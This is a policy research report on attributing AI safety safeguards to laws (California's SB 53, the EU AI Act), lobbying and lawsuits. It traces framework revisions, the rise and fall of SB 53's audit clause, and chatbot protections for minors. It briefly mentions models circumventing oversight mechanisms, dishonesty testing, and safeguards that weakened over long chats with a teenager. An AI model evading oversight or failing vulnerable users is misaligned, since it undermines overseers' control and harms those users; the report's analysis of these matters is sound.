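Zhu's list of framework versions, most of them dated to the day, is the best test of timing. Seven of the twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) published their first framework, in xAI's case a draft, between 3 and 17 February 2025. No law explains this cluster, the tightest on the list, but the Paris summit deadline probably does. Companies evidently respond even to deadlines that carry no penalty, so a framework published just before a legal deadline is weaker evidence of fear of the law than it seems.

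According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to do so. On 30 December xAI reissued its "Risk Management Framework" as the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title close to the term used in SB 53. Zhu counted nine material changes in that revision, three of which strengthened a commitment and five of which added one.

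OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before fines could begin under the EU AI Act as passed. In California, OpenAI was complying with a law already in force, although it had its older Preparedness Framework in the meantime. In Europe, it could have been acting ahead of enforcement.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they wrote these two documents to meet legal requirements. It is less clear how much of the content would have existed without those requirements.

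### Wording

Particular legal clauses influenced the wording of these documents. Zhu found that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's compliance framework repeats, almost word for word, SB 53's 30-day rule on justifying changes, and adds a changelog. OpenAI also promises to publish changes and justifications for material updates in a changelog within 30 days. The EU Code requires a changelog but SB 53 does not, so each company's clause looks like a combination of Californian and European rules.

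OpenAI's borrowing goes further. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The statute also requires developers to explain how they manage risks from using their own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI writes that its process covers some internal uses "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company is very unlikely to have arrived at this phrase independently.

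Companies may also share wording because they copied the same sample. METR (2025) published a sample framework, last updated in August 2025, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on companies' existing policies. METR put it in the public domain so that anyone could copy it. If two companies use the same sentence resembling the EU Code, they may have copied it from METR's sample, and METR would then deserve some credit for spreading the rule. Checking when the phrase first appeared and whether the sample contains it would help to settle this.

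The law did not always strengthen companies' policies. In its first framework, written before the law set a minimum, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the document. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in both SB 53 and the EU Code. Microsoft attributed the change to "regulatory obligations" in its changelog.

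Something similar may have happened at xAI. Until June 2026, its framework required a model to have a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK before release. The June revision replaced that number with a general statement about "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a "margin of security". "Systemic risk" is the European term, and the revision came about five weeks before the date originally set for fines under the Act. xAI published no explanation, so the link to the Act is only an inference from the wording and the date. If it is right, the European rules deserve credit for a fuller procedure and some responsibility for the loss of a number that outsiders could check.

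### Features that belong to one jurisdiction

OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It also promises a remediation plan if it does not adhere to the European Code, and the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. If OpenAI had adopted the updating rule out of conviction, it would have had little reason to limit the rule to models under European law.

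Harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's behavior or opinions on a large scale, is a better example because it appears in more than one company's documents. The EU Code covers it, but SB 53 does not. Anthropic added preliminary risk tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, whereas the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, by its own account, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI includes manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework but calls its approach exploratory and doubts that pre-release tests are the best way to address the risk. The European drafters therefore have a strong claim to credit for the inclusion of manipulation in both companies' frameworks. It is less clear whether this led to much safety work, since both companies describe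 the category as immature.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy influenced the risk thresholds in its legal compliance framework more than the reverse. Anthropic revised the policy on 8 July 2026, and on 24 July it changed the framework's threshold for automated research to match. The framework's June revision also cited the policy. SB 53 required Anthropic to have thresholds in a binding document, but Anthropic's policy team chose them.

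At least one commitment moved from Anthropic's voluntary policy to its legal compliance framework. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed detailed plans for auditing its security program. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the compliance framework, which says in general terms that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. If Congress overrode the state laws and Anthropic then withdrew the framework, this commitment could disappear too, although it began as voluntary.

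### Coverage

Comparing companies inside and outside a law's scope should be more informative than comparing dates. Among Zhu's twelve developers, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had published only one numbered or dated version of their frameworks by July 2026. The other seven had revised theirs, and they include all five companies that the Future of Life Institute named. This looks like an effect of the law, since SB 53 is meant to cover the developers of the largest models.

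Their models were also improving fastest, and a framework for a more capable model needs revising whether or not a law exists. Naver, a South Korean company that probably falls outside SB 53, revised its framework in July 2026. Mistral, based in the EU, still had no public framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. European law allows a company to give its framework to regulators privately, so the lack of a public one is not evidence that the law had no effect. It is also uncertain which companies SB 53 covers, because its threshold depends on computing power, which developers rarely disclose.

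### When the threat recedes

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 should have been a useful test of whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a response to the bill. On 15 October, Anthropic issued a second version of the policy, which replaced the original promise of a pause with a provision allowing the chief executive and another officer to approve interim measures, though a narrower promise to pause training remained until 2026. Zhu classified 47 of the revision's 79 material changes as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment. Someone who believes the policy was a response to the bill could cite these changes as proof.

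The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic probably started drafting well before the veto and the threat of regulation remained. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of *SB 53*, Newsom's veto message promised that California "will not abandon its responsibility", and he then convened the expert group whose report led to that bill. The EU AI Act was already law. Companies in general did not retreat either, as seven published their first frameworks in February 2025, less than five months after the veto.

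Federal moves against the state laws have not provided a clean test either, because companies must still comply with those laws unless they are overridden. Anthropic updated its compliance framework in July 2026, a month after House members proposed suspending state AI laws, and OpenAI asked Congress to build on those laws.

Some promises weakened while the laws were taking effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all loosened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. In April 2026, for example, Meta changed its response to a "high" risk rating from not releasing the model to deploying it with mitigations. None of the three state laws requires a company to stop. One explanation is that companies kept stricter promises while they feared a stricter law, and relaxed them once legislators had settled for weaker laws. That would resemble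 the weak control that Héritier and Eckert found once the threat of legislation was gone. Anthropic's explanation, according to GovAI, is that the level of risk depends on every developer and that a company which slowed down alone would fall behind. Weaker promises in 2026 are consistent with both explanations. A serious bill with a stopping rule would help distinguish them, because only under the first explanation would we expect companies to restore their pledges before the vote.

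### Putting a number on the effect

The standard way to estimate a law's effect is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among companies the law covers with the change among similar companies it does not cover. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, and that the law affects neither group before the start date the investigator has chosen. Anticipatory compliance violates the second assumption.

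Suppose that 20 per cent of covered companies had a safeguard before the bill was introduced, 70 per cent had it the day before the law took effect, and 90 per cent had it a year later. Among other companies, the figures were 20, 30 and 40 per cent. From the day before the law took effect, covered companies gained 20 points and the others gained 10, so the estimated effect of the law is 10 points. From before the bill, they gained 70 and 20 points, so the estimate is 50. An investigator who chose the later start date would attribute most of the law's effect to the companies' own initiative.

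Starting the estimate earlier creates a different problem. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025, and seven companies published their first frameworks within six weeks of that date. An estimate starting then could credit the bill with frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul months earlier. Legislators also added the duty to publish a framework only after the bill's introduction.

AI developers also face shared shocks. Zhu's list contains one revision from 2024, eight from 2025, and ten from January to early July 2026, five of them by Anthropic. Revisions became more frequent after SB 53 took effect, but in the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A company that rewrote its policy on cyberattacks that spring could have been reacting to Mythos, to a legal deadline, or to both.

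When a developer uses one framework worldwide, a Californian rule changes what people in Texas and Japan get, so a comparison between places will show little or no effect even if the rule was decisive. Comparisons between companies will also understate the rule's effect if firms outside the law copy those within it.

Zhu's study is probably the closest attempt at a quantitative test, though it concerns SB 53's requirement to justify changes rather than the adoption of frameworks. Zhu measured how often companies' own accounts failed to identify a material change clearly. The rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five afterwards. If the requirement had made companies more open, the rate should have fallen. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few revisions, and the differences between companies support that caution. Anthropic's rate rose from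 56 to 67 per cent between its two revisions, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. One of the five later revisions is Naver's, which SB 53 probably does not cover, but leaving it out does not change the later rate.

Comparing clauses might work better than comparing companies. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use. An investigator could record when each company first addressed each topic, and compare those dates with those for topics the statute leaves out, such as conditions for halting development. Seven companies and ten topics would give 70 observations instead of seven, but far fewer than 70 would be independent, because the same staff write a company's whole framework. Zhu's collection of versions would supply most of the texts, but not the first three versions of Anthropic's compliance framework,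 which are no longer on the site that hosted them. Legislators chose many of the topics because leading companies already covered them, so the comparison would tend to understate the law's effect.

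## Case studies: tracing one safeguard's history

Comparisons need many companies or many clauses, and for AI safeguards there are seldom enough of either. An investigator can instead take one safeguard and work out how it came about, or why legislators dropped it. Political scientists call this process tracing. The investigator tests each rival explanation against the evidence that should exist at each step from cause to outcome if that explanation were true.

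The requirement for frontier developers to undergo outside assessment is a good case to practise on. Between July 2025 and July 2026, California's legislators added it to a bill and then removed it, New York's governor signed a law without it, and Illinois made it binding.

### The steps and the four tests

The investigator begins by listing the competing explanations, including mundane ones. If a clause disappears from a bill, for example, companies may have lobbied against it, the governor's office may have asked legislators to remove it, or the legislators may have decided it was unworkable.

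The next step is to break each explanation into links. If lobbying removed the clause, companies knew about it and disliked it, they told somebody with power over the text, that person gave way because of what they heard, and the text changed afterwards. Each link would leave different traces. Dislike might show up in a letter to a committee, contact in a lobbying report or a diary, the decision to give way in a message or in testimony, and the change itself in two dated versions of the bill. The investigator writes down these expected traces before searching, which makes it harder to treat every discovery as confirmation, and then adjusts their confidence in each explanation according to what turns up.

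Some traces matter far more than others. In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test, which later writers defined by whether an explanation must pass the test to be true and whether passing is enough to establish it.

| Test | Passing is necessary | Passing is sufficient | Effect of passing | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely |
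| Hoop | Yes | No | Still in the running | Ruled out |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Established | Slightly less likely |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Established, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out |

A rise in a trade association's lobbying spending is straw-in-the-wind evidence, since the association may have spent the money on something else. To pass a hoop test, the lobbying explanation requires that companies knew of the clause before it was removed. If they didn't, the explanation fails, and if they did, it remains possible but unproven. An email in which the bill's author tells an association that the clause is coming out at its request would be a smoking gun, but its absence does little to weaken the explanation because most successful lobbying produces no such email. Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a bank camera that films the robbers' faces, which identifies them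 and clears everyone else, but legislative negotiations rarely produce evidence like that.

### Weighing evidence with numbers

Real evidence usually falls somewhere between these types, and Bayes's rule deals with the cases in between. It compares how likely a piece of evidence would be under each explanation:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability if B is true)

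Suppose a clause is missing, and an investigator thinks it equally likely that companies' lobbying or the governor's office removed it. The investigator then finds that the clause disappeared soon after an industry letter. With invented numbers, the probability of this timing is 0.6 if lobbying was the cause and 0.1 if the governor's office was. The odds in favour of lobbying go from 1:1 to 6:1, so its probability rises from 50 to 86 per cent.

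Then a dated message turns up, showing that the governor's staff had asked for the removal before the letter arrived. Such a message has a probability of 0.1 if lobbying was the cause and 0.4 if the governor's office was. The odds in favour of lobbying therefore fall by a factor of four, from 6:1 to 1.5:1. Lobbying is still the more likely explanation, but its probability is now 60 per cent.

This arithmetic works only if the explanations exclude each other, and here they may not. Companies could have lobbied the governor's staff, who then asked for the removal. If we add that as explanation C, give all three an equal chance at the start, and assume that the letter has probability 0.6 and the message 0.4 if C is true, then C comes out at about 71 per cent, direct lobbying at 18 and the governor's office acting alone at 12. An investigator who considered only A and B would miss the most likely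 explanation.

### How the audit clause entered SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required outside auditors in 2024. In the long passages of the veto message that legislative staff later quoted, Governor Newsom complained that the bill covered only the largest models, applied strict standards to basic functions and lacked an empirical basis, but he did not complain about audits. The experts he convened later favoured outside scrutiny. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes their finding that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

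Wiener's 8 July 2025 rewrite of SB 53 nevertheless did not require audits. It required developers to explain the extent to which they used third parties, if any. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, Wiener called the text "a working draft" that would change in response to feedback.

Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed adding annual audits from 2030, Wiener agreed, and the bill passed the committee 10–0. The auditor would check whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check. A summary would go to the attorney general within 30 days. The committee's staff compared letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams, and wrote that government should help create a market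 for auditors where commercial demand did not. They cited the experts' report, SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as precedents.

The committee therefore has the best claim to have revived the clause in 2025. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had already authored two other bills on AI auditing. The bill's sponsors seem to have cared less about audits. Their letter of support, which the committee's staff printed alongside the new clause, lists four of the experts' recommendations that SB 53 would carry out, and outside assessment is not among them.

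The experts deserve less credit than the staff implied. They had praised third-party evaluation because thousands of people could take part, and those people would be independent and more diverse than a developer's staff. They were describing open testing of models for dangers. The clause required something narrower, an audit of whether a company had kept its own rules, and someone could reasonably support the testing but oppose the audit.

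### Why the clause came out

The bill still contained the audits when the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) considered it on 20 August, but the text of 5 September did not. The committee passed the bill "as amended" on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

The best single piece of evidence comes from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had to hear the bill again on 11 September because the amendments were so extensive. Its staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in thirteen ways "to address opposition concerns", and they listed the loss of the audits first. Because these staff had worked on the clause, their account is close to conclusive evidence of industry pressure.

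But the phrase "opposition concerns" covers all thirteen changes, and it fits one of them badly. Legislators had also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. In a letter that the staff printed in the same document, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to that threshold, arguing that the bill should be based on a model's risk and not its developer's size. Other opponents may have welcomed the change, since the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had worried about burdens on smaller firms. Still, the phrase summarizes the package too loosely to prove why each item changed.

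In the hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration" on the amendments. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, also described negotiations with the governor's administration. The governor explanation therefore passes its hoop test. Neither man said who had asked for which change, and nobody at the hearing, including Bauer-Kahan, mentioned audits.

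Billen added that the amendments brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations. That claim does not hold for audits, because the deleted audit clause, as the committee's staff noted, had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

Two practical explanations are slightly more plausible. One is cost to the state. The Appropriations Committee's staff expected the Department of Justice to need about $2 million a year and eight employees to run the law, but they gave no separate figure for audits, which developers would have paid for. The other is a shortage of competent auditors. Commenters on the experts' draft report had warned that the field was immature, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later considered SB 813, a bill to set standards for AI auditors. Legislators might try such a bill first if they thought the profession unready. But the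 2030 start date already addressed that worry, and legislators who still had doubts could have postponed the audit duty again instead of deleting it.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amended text appeared, which could suggest that the company had bargained for the removal. The timing is weak evidence, since a company might wait for a nearly final text before endorsing it. In its letter, Anthropic praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill and did not mention audits.

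Published opposition letters are of limited help. The three associations wrote theirs after the clause was removed, and the earlier letter they cite is dated 12 July, four days before the committee added the clause. The Chamber of Progress's arguments were already in the committee's analysis of 16 July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) described "renewed tech objections" that day, but to the bill as a whole.

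The explanation that best fits the evidence is that companies objected and the governor's office took up at least some of their objections in the negotiations. This would account for both the staff's phrase and the administration's presence. Direct pressure on Wiener remains possible. It is less likely that the administration acted purely on its own view, because it would have been overriding its own experts and the staff would have had less reason to write about opposition. The evidence doesn't show whether Newsom would have vetoed a bill with audits in it, so it can't settle whether Wiener had to give them up.

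### New York, Illinois and Europe

CSIS reports that the initial version of New York's RAISE Act included audits and the signed text did not. The first step is to establish when the audit clause disappeared. Governor Hochul's bargaining in December 2025 and California's decision that September are both possible causes if the clause lasted until December, but neither is if legislators removed it before their June vote.

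The evidence favours the earlier date. When the California committee's staff wrote in July that the RAISE Act required audits, they cited an early print of the bill. That autumn, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, the Future of Privacy Forum listed the ways in which it was stricter than SB 53. The list included its penalties and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, but not audits. The Forum also treated SB 53 as the only one of the two bills with whistleblower protections, while the California staff believed that both had them. The staff had probably read a superseded version, and the successive prints of the New York bill would show whether they had.

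California's committee may have added audits partly because its staff mistakenly thought New York had just passed them. If so, New York's early drafters might deserve some credit for the California clause, even if their own colleagues had already deleted the original.

Illinois is harder to explain because its audit clause stayed in. The political mood may have changed. Governor Pritzker signed the law three months after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, which, according to CSIS, led even a deregulatory White House to consider government review of models before release. A simple test is to find when the audit clause entered the Illinois bill. If it was there before April 2026, Mythos cannot explain why legislators wrote it, although it might explain why nobody managed to remove it. Alternatively, companies may have fought less hard in Illinois, or had no ally in the governor's office.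 Transcripts of floor debates and the witness slips on which people register support or opposition may help test this.

In Europe, industry opposition was not enough on its own to remove such a duty. Companies complained that compulsory outside evaluation went beyond the EU AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The Code of Practice kept the duty in a softer form. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it cannot find suitable experts. Bengio's phrase is very like the California staff's remark about students and exams, but the comparison is so common that the similarity is hardly any evidence that one borrowed from the other.

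### What the method cannot settle

Most of the records that would settle the California case are unavailable. California's public-records laws exempt correspondence with the governor's office and with individual legislators, which is where a request to drop the audits would be. Companies and associations that hire lobbyists must file quarterly reports, but these list the bills lobbied on and the money spent, not the clauses at issue. The report for July to September 2025 covers both the addition and the removal of the audits, so it doesn't show whether a company lobbied before or after either event.

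How much a missing record counts against an explanation depends on how likely the record was to survive. Suppose an industry letter against the audits would be in the published file with probability 0.3 if lobbying was the cause and 0.1 if it was not. Failing to find one then lowers the probability that lobbying was the cause only from 50 to 44 per cent. Defenders of process tracing make this point to critics who think gaps in the record invalidate the method. It also applies to investigators who treat an empty file as proof that no lobbying took place.

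The records that do exist can mislead. Bloomberg Law reported the July committee vote as 9–0, but the official count was 10–0. On 12 September the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) recorded the Assembly's vote as 45–7, while LegiScan has 59–7, probably because members added their votes later. More seriously, the same office reprinted the sponsors' letter as an argument for the final bill, although the letter praises a power for the attorney general that legislators had deleted a week earlier. The letter is therefore not evidence of what the sponsors thought of the final text.

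A second objection is that investigators can pick the evidence that suits them. The experts' slogan, "trust but verify", is an example. In July the committee's staff used it to justify audits. In September Anthropic wrote that SB 53, which by then had no audits, put the principle into practice through disclosure. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues described the law as one that lets government bodies do the verifying. A writer could use the slogan to argue either that the final bill honoured the experts or that it betrayed them. Defenders respond that investigators should ask how likely each quotation would be under every rival explanation. Supporters of the bill would have quoted the slogan no matter who removed the audits, so it should not change anyone's mind about who did.

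The probabilities are the easiest part of the method to criticise. In the invented example, suppose that, if the governor's office was responsible, the removal would have followed an industry letter with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The letter then raises the lobbying explanation to only 67 per cent, and the message lowers it to 33, so changing one guess makes the governor's office the more likely explanation. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have worked out the Bayesian version in detail, advise researchers to imagine that each explanation is true in turn and ask how surprising the evidence would be. Defenders add that historians who avoid numbers make the same judgements without showing them. This is a fair reason to use numbers to find out what a disagreement depends on, but not to report "60 per cent" as a finding. If the ranking changes within a reasonable range of guesses,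 the evidence does not decide between the explanations.

Finally, one case shows little about others. Whatever happened in Sacramento in those sixteen days doesn't show that governors' offices usually weaken safety bills. The usual reply is that credit for a particular safeguard concerns only that case, and that several traced cases can be compared afterwards. The audit clause gives this reply some support, because comparing California with Illinois weakens the auditor-shortage explanation for California. Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, two years before California's would have.

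### Two other ways to measure influence

In 2008 the political scientist Andreas Dür compared process tracing with two other methods of measuring interest groups' influence in the European Union. Both of those other methods could be applied to the audit clause.

Researchers can ask participants, or well-placed observers, who had influence. This captures phone calls and corridor conversations that leave no written record. Researchers could also survey everyone who negotiated SB 53 and ask about the audits separately from the other twelve changes. But people have reasons to exaggerate or play down their own part, and unlike witnesses in a lawsuit, they do not answer under oath.

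The other method compares what each group said it wanted with what it got. This report scores a law's treatment of outside assessment from 0 to 2: 0 if the law does not mention it, 1 if developers must disclose any use of it, and 2 if audits are compulsory from 2030. The final SB 53 scores 1, and the privacy committee wanted 2. If the trade associations wanted 0, both sides ended one point from their goal, and the method gives a draw. If the associations would have been content with disclosure, they won outright. Their published letters do not show which outcome they wanted.

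Companies' own positions mattered as well as those of the trade associations. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill, and Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. An attribution method cannot score a company on preferences it keeps private.

A major advantage of comparing goals with results is that it counts influence through any channel, including unrecorded ones. The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish influence from luck. A firm that disliked audits but did nothing gets the same score as an association that spent the summer lobbying against them. The method also ignores how a bill reached its final form, so SB 53 would score 1 even if the committee had never proposed audits.

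Dür recommended combining the methods. For state AI laws, a researcher could score dozens of clauses to find those where one side did surprisingly well, trace the history of those few, and use interviews only for links the documents don't establish. In California, the researcher would interview Wiener, Bauer-Kahan and the governor's staff to find out who first proposed dropping the audits, and when.

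## Lawsuits and sworn testimony

A governor's aide can decline to tell a researcher who wanted the audits gone, but a company facing a lawsuit has less choice about what it discloses. During discovery, the pretrial stage of an American civil case, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This can reveal facts that nobody would otherwise publish, such as the week engineers started work on a feature. A lawsuit can also produce a safeguard directly, if a judge orders one or a company agrees to one in a settlement.

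### What each kind of record is worth

For questions of credit, court records differ a great deal in weight. This table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement or court order that prescribes a safeguard | The company owes the safeguard because of the suit, from a known date | The company may already have adopted it |
| Internal documents from discovery | When work began, and what reason staff gave at the time | Lawyers choose which ones to put before the court |
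| Trial testimony | A participant's account, after cross-examination | Faulty memory, and a stake in the outcome |
| Deposition (sworn questioning before trial) | The same, though courts often see only excerpts | The same, and lawyers pick the excerpts |
| Complaint | What the plaintiffs asked for, and when | Nobody has tested the allegations |

Even court records, the strongest kind of record, need to be checked against what would have happened without the lawsuit. In May 2022 the facial-recognition company Clearview AI settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) by accepting a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies access to its database of faces. The ban clearly came from the suit, but in 2020 Clearview had already told a court in another case that it was closing private companies' accounts. The ACLU therefore has a better claim to have made the change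 permanent than to have caused it.

Internal documents rank above testimony because employees usually write them before anyone is arguing about credit. A witness explaining in 2026 why a team built something in 2024 may by then have a reason to favor one account.

Complaints are weak evidence of what a company did, but some parts are stronger than others. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and their lawyers revised the claims that October in *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*. The lawyers quote Adam's conversations with ChatGPT at length and reprint OpenAI's published rules for the chatbot, which anyone can check. They also allege, "on information and belief", that OpenAI's internal reports showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises. Lawyers use that phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

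### Chatbot protections for minors, 2024 to 2026

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that play fictional or famous characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, spent months in such chats and then died by suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a page by lawyers on Garcia's side, calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. The Raines' suit came ten months later.

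| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Sewell Setzer III dies |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| 23 October 2024 | Character.AI publicises new safety features in a message of condolence |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Character.AI introduces parental controls |
| 11 April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
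| 21 May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of Garcia's case proceed |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI, which promises parental controls "soon" |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI describes the controls and promises them within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, orders seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children |
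| 16 September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify to a Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI announces a plan to predict users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's limit takes effect |
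| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

Sources disagree on when Garcia filed her suit. Law360's docket listing, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, gives 22 October, while NewsNation's *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot* reported that she filed on Wednesday, which was the 23rd. The difference matters because Character.AI publicised its new features on the 23rd. If Garcia filed on the 22nd, the company was responding to a suit already before the court, but if she filed on the 23rd, it may have publicised the features before she sued.

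### The first changes at Character.AI

Garcia asked for filters on harmful content, warnings to underage users and their parents, and limits on the collection of minors' data, according to NewsNation. The features Character.AI publicised included one that responded when the software detected words related to suicide, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company is unlikely to have built these features in a day. It said it had spent heavily on trust and safety over the previous six months (Anderson, 2024, *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*).

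If the company's account is true, the work began in April 2024, six months before October, which was after Sewell's death but before Garcia's suit. The death could have prompted the work if Character.AI knew about it, so the date the company learned of the death would matter more than the filing date.

The evidence for Garcia's influence is stronger for the December safety features. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported on 12 December that the company said it had developed its model for teenagers "in the past month". Work in that period would have started after Garcia sued and probably before the Texas families did. The Texas suit is therefore unlikely to have caused the model's development, though it may have affected when Character.AI announced it. Garcia's influence is also uncertain, because Anderson's October summary already mentions features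 for minors, and the new model may have been the next step in an existing plan.

### OpenAI's parental controls

The Raines' lawyers filed *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025) on 26 August, and OpenAI promised parental controls the same day in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company did not mention the suit, but wrote that it had planned to share more after its next major update and that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to speak sooner. This small admission against interest is good evidence that the cases brought the announcement forward, though OpenAI did not say that they brought the controls forward.

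A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it had already begun building features for families "earlier this year". It listed linked accounts, rules for how ChatGPT answers teenagers, switches for memory and chat history, and alerts to parents when the system detects acute distress. On 16 September, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it added blackout hours, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT, and called them "a new control". The company also wrote that it had spent the previous two weeks expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. These outsiders therefore have a better claim to credit for the blackout hours than for the controls as a whole.

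When OpenAI launched its parental controls, it said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that the advocacy group Common Sense Media and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped to inform its approach. The two attorneys general were also reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan at the time, so their advice would have been hard to ignore.

Only the August complaint can show whether the Raines asked for the controls before the launch. In the amended complaint, they ask that OpenAI report to parents when minors express suicidal thoughts, which is close to the distress alerts, but their lawyers dated that version 22 October, more than three weeks after the launch. Its list of demands also jumps from (b) to (d), a sign that somebody had edited it.

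The Raines' lawyers wrote that OpenAI "has sought credit" for the controls, which they called cosmetic changes hastily introduced in response to public backlash. They did not claim the controls as a victory. They had a reason to dismiss them, because a family asking a court to order safeguards would not want to concede that the company had already supplied them. The lawyers also alleged that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI said human reviewers contact parents if they see signs of acute distress. Both statements could be true if many such conversations never reach the reviewers.

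OpenAI's testing for self-harm over several exchanges clearly did not result from the suit, because it began before the lawyers filed. The lawyers argue that OpenAI admitted its protections weaken in long conversations only after the suit had exposed its testing methods. But they rely on the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on 7 August, 19 days before they filed. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 per cent when testers asked single questions and 73.5 per cent when they tested it over several exchanges.

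Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted that Character.AI had introduced parental controls in March that were similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's controls could be partly a response to this competitor, which had acted while Garcia's suit was pending.

### Why Character.AI shut teenagers out

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s went further than its rivals had gone. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the limit applied from 25 November 2025. The possible causes had piled up by then, and observers chose different ones:

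- The company said it acted at least partly because of regulators' inquiries, according to Nolan (2025), *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Futurism pointed out that its announcement did not mention the lawsuits.
- Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cited pressure from lawmakers and a "raft of lawsuits".
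- Edwards (2025), in *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, thought that attention from officials had probably pushed the company.
- ParentsTogether, an advocacy group, listed parents who had spoken out, lawsuits, and research that its own sister organisation had helped to produce.

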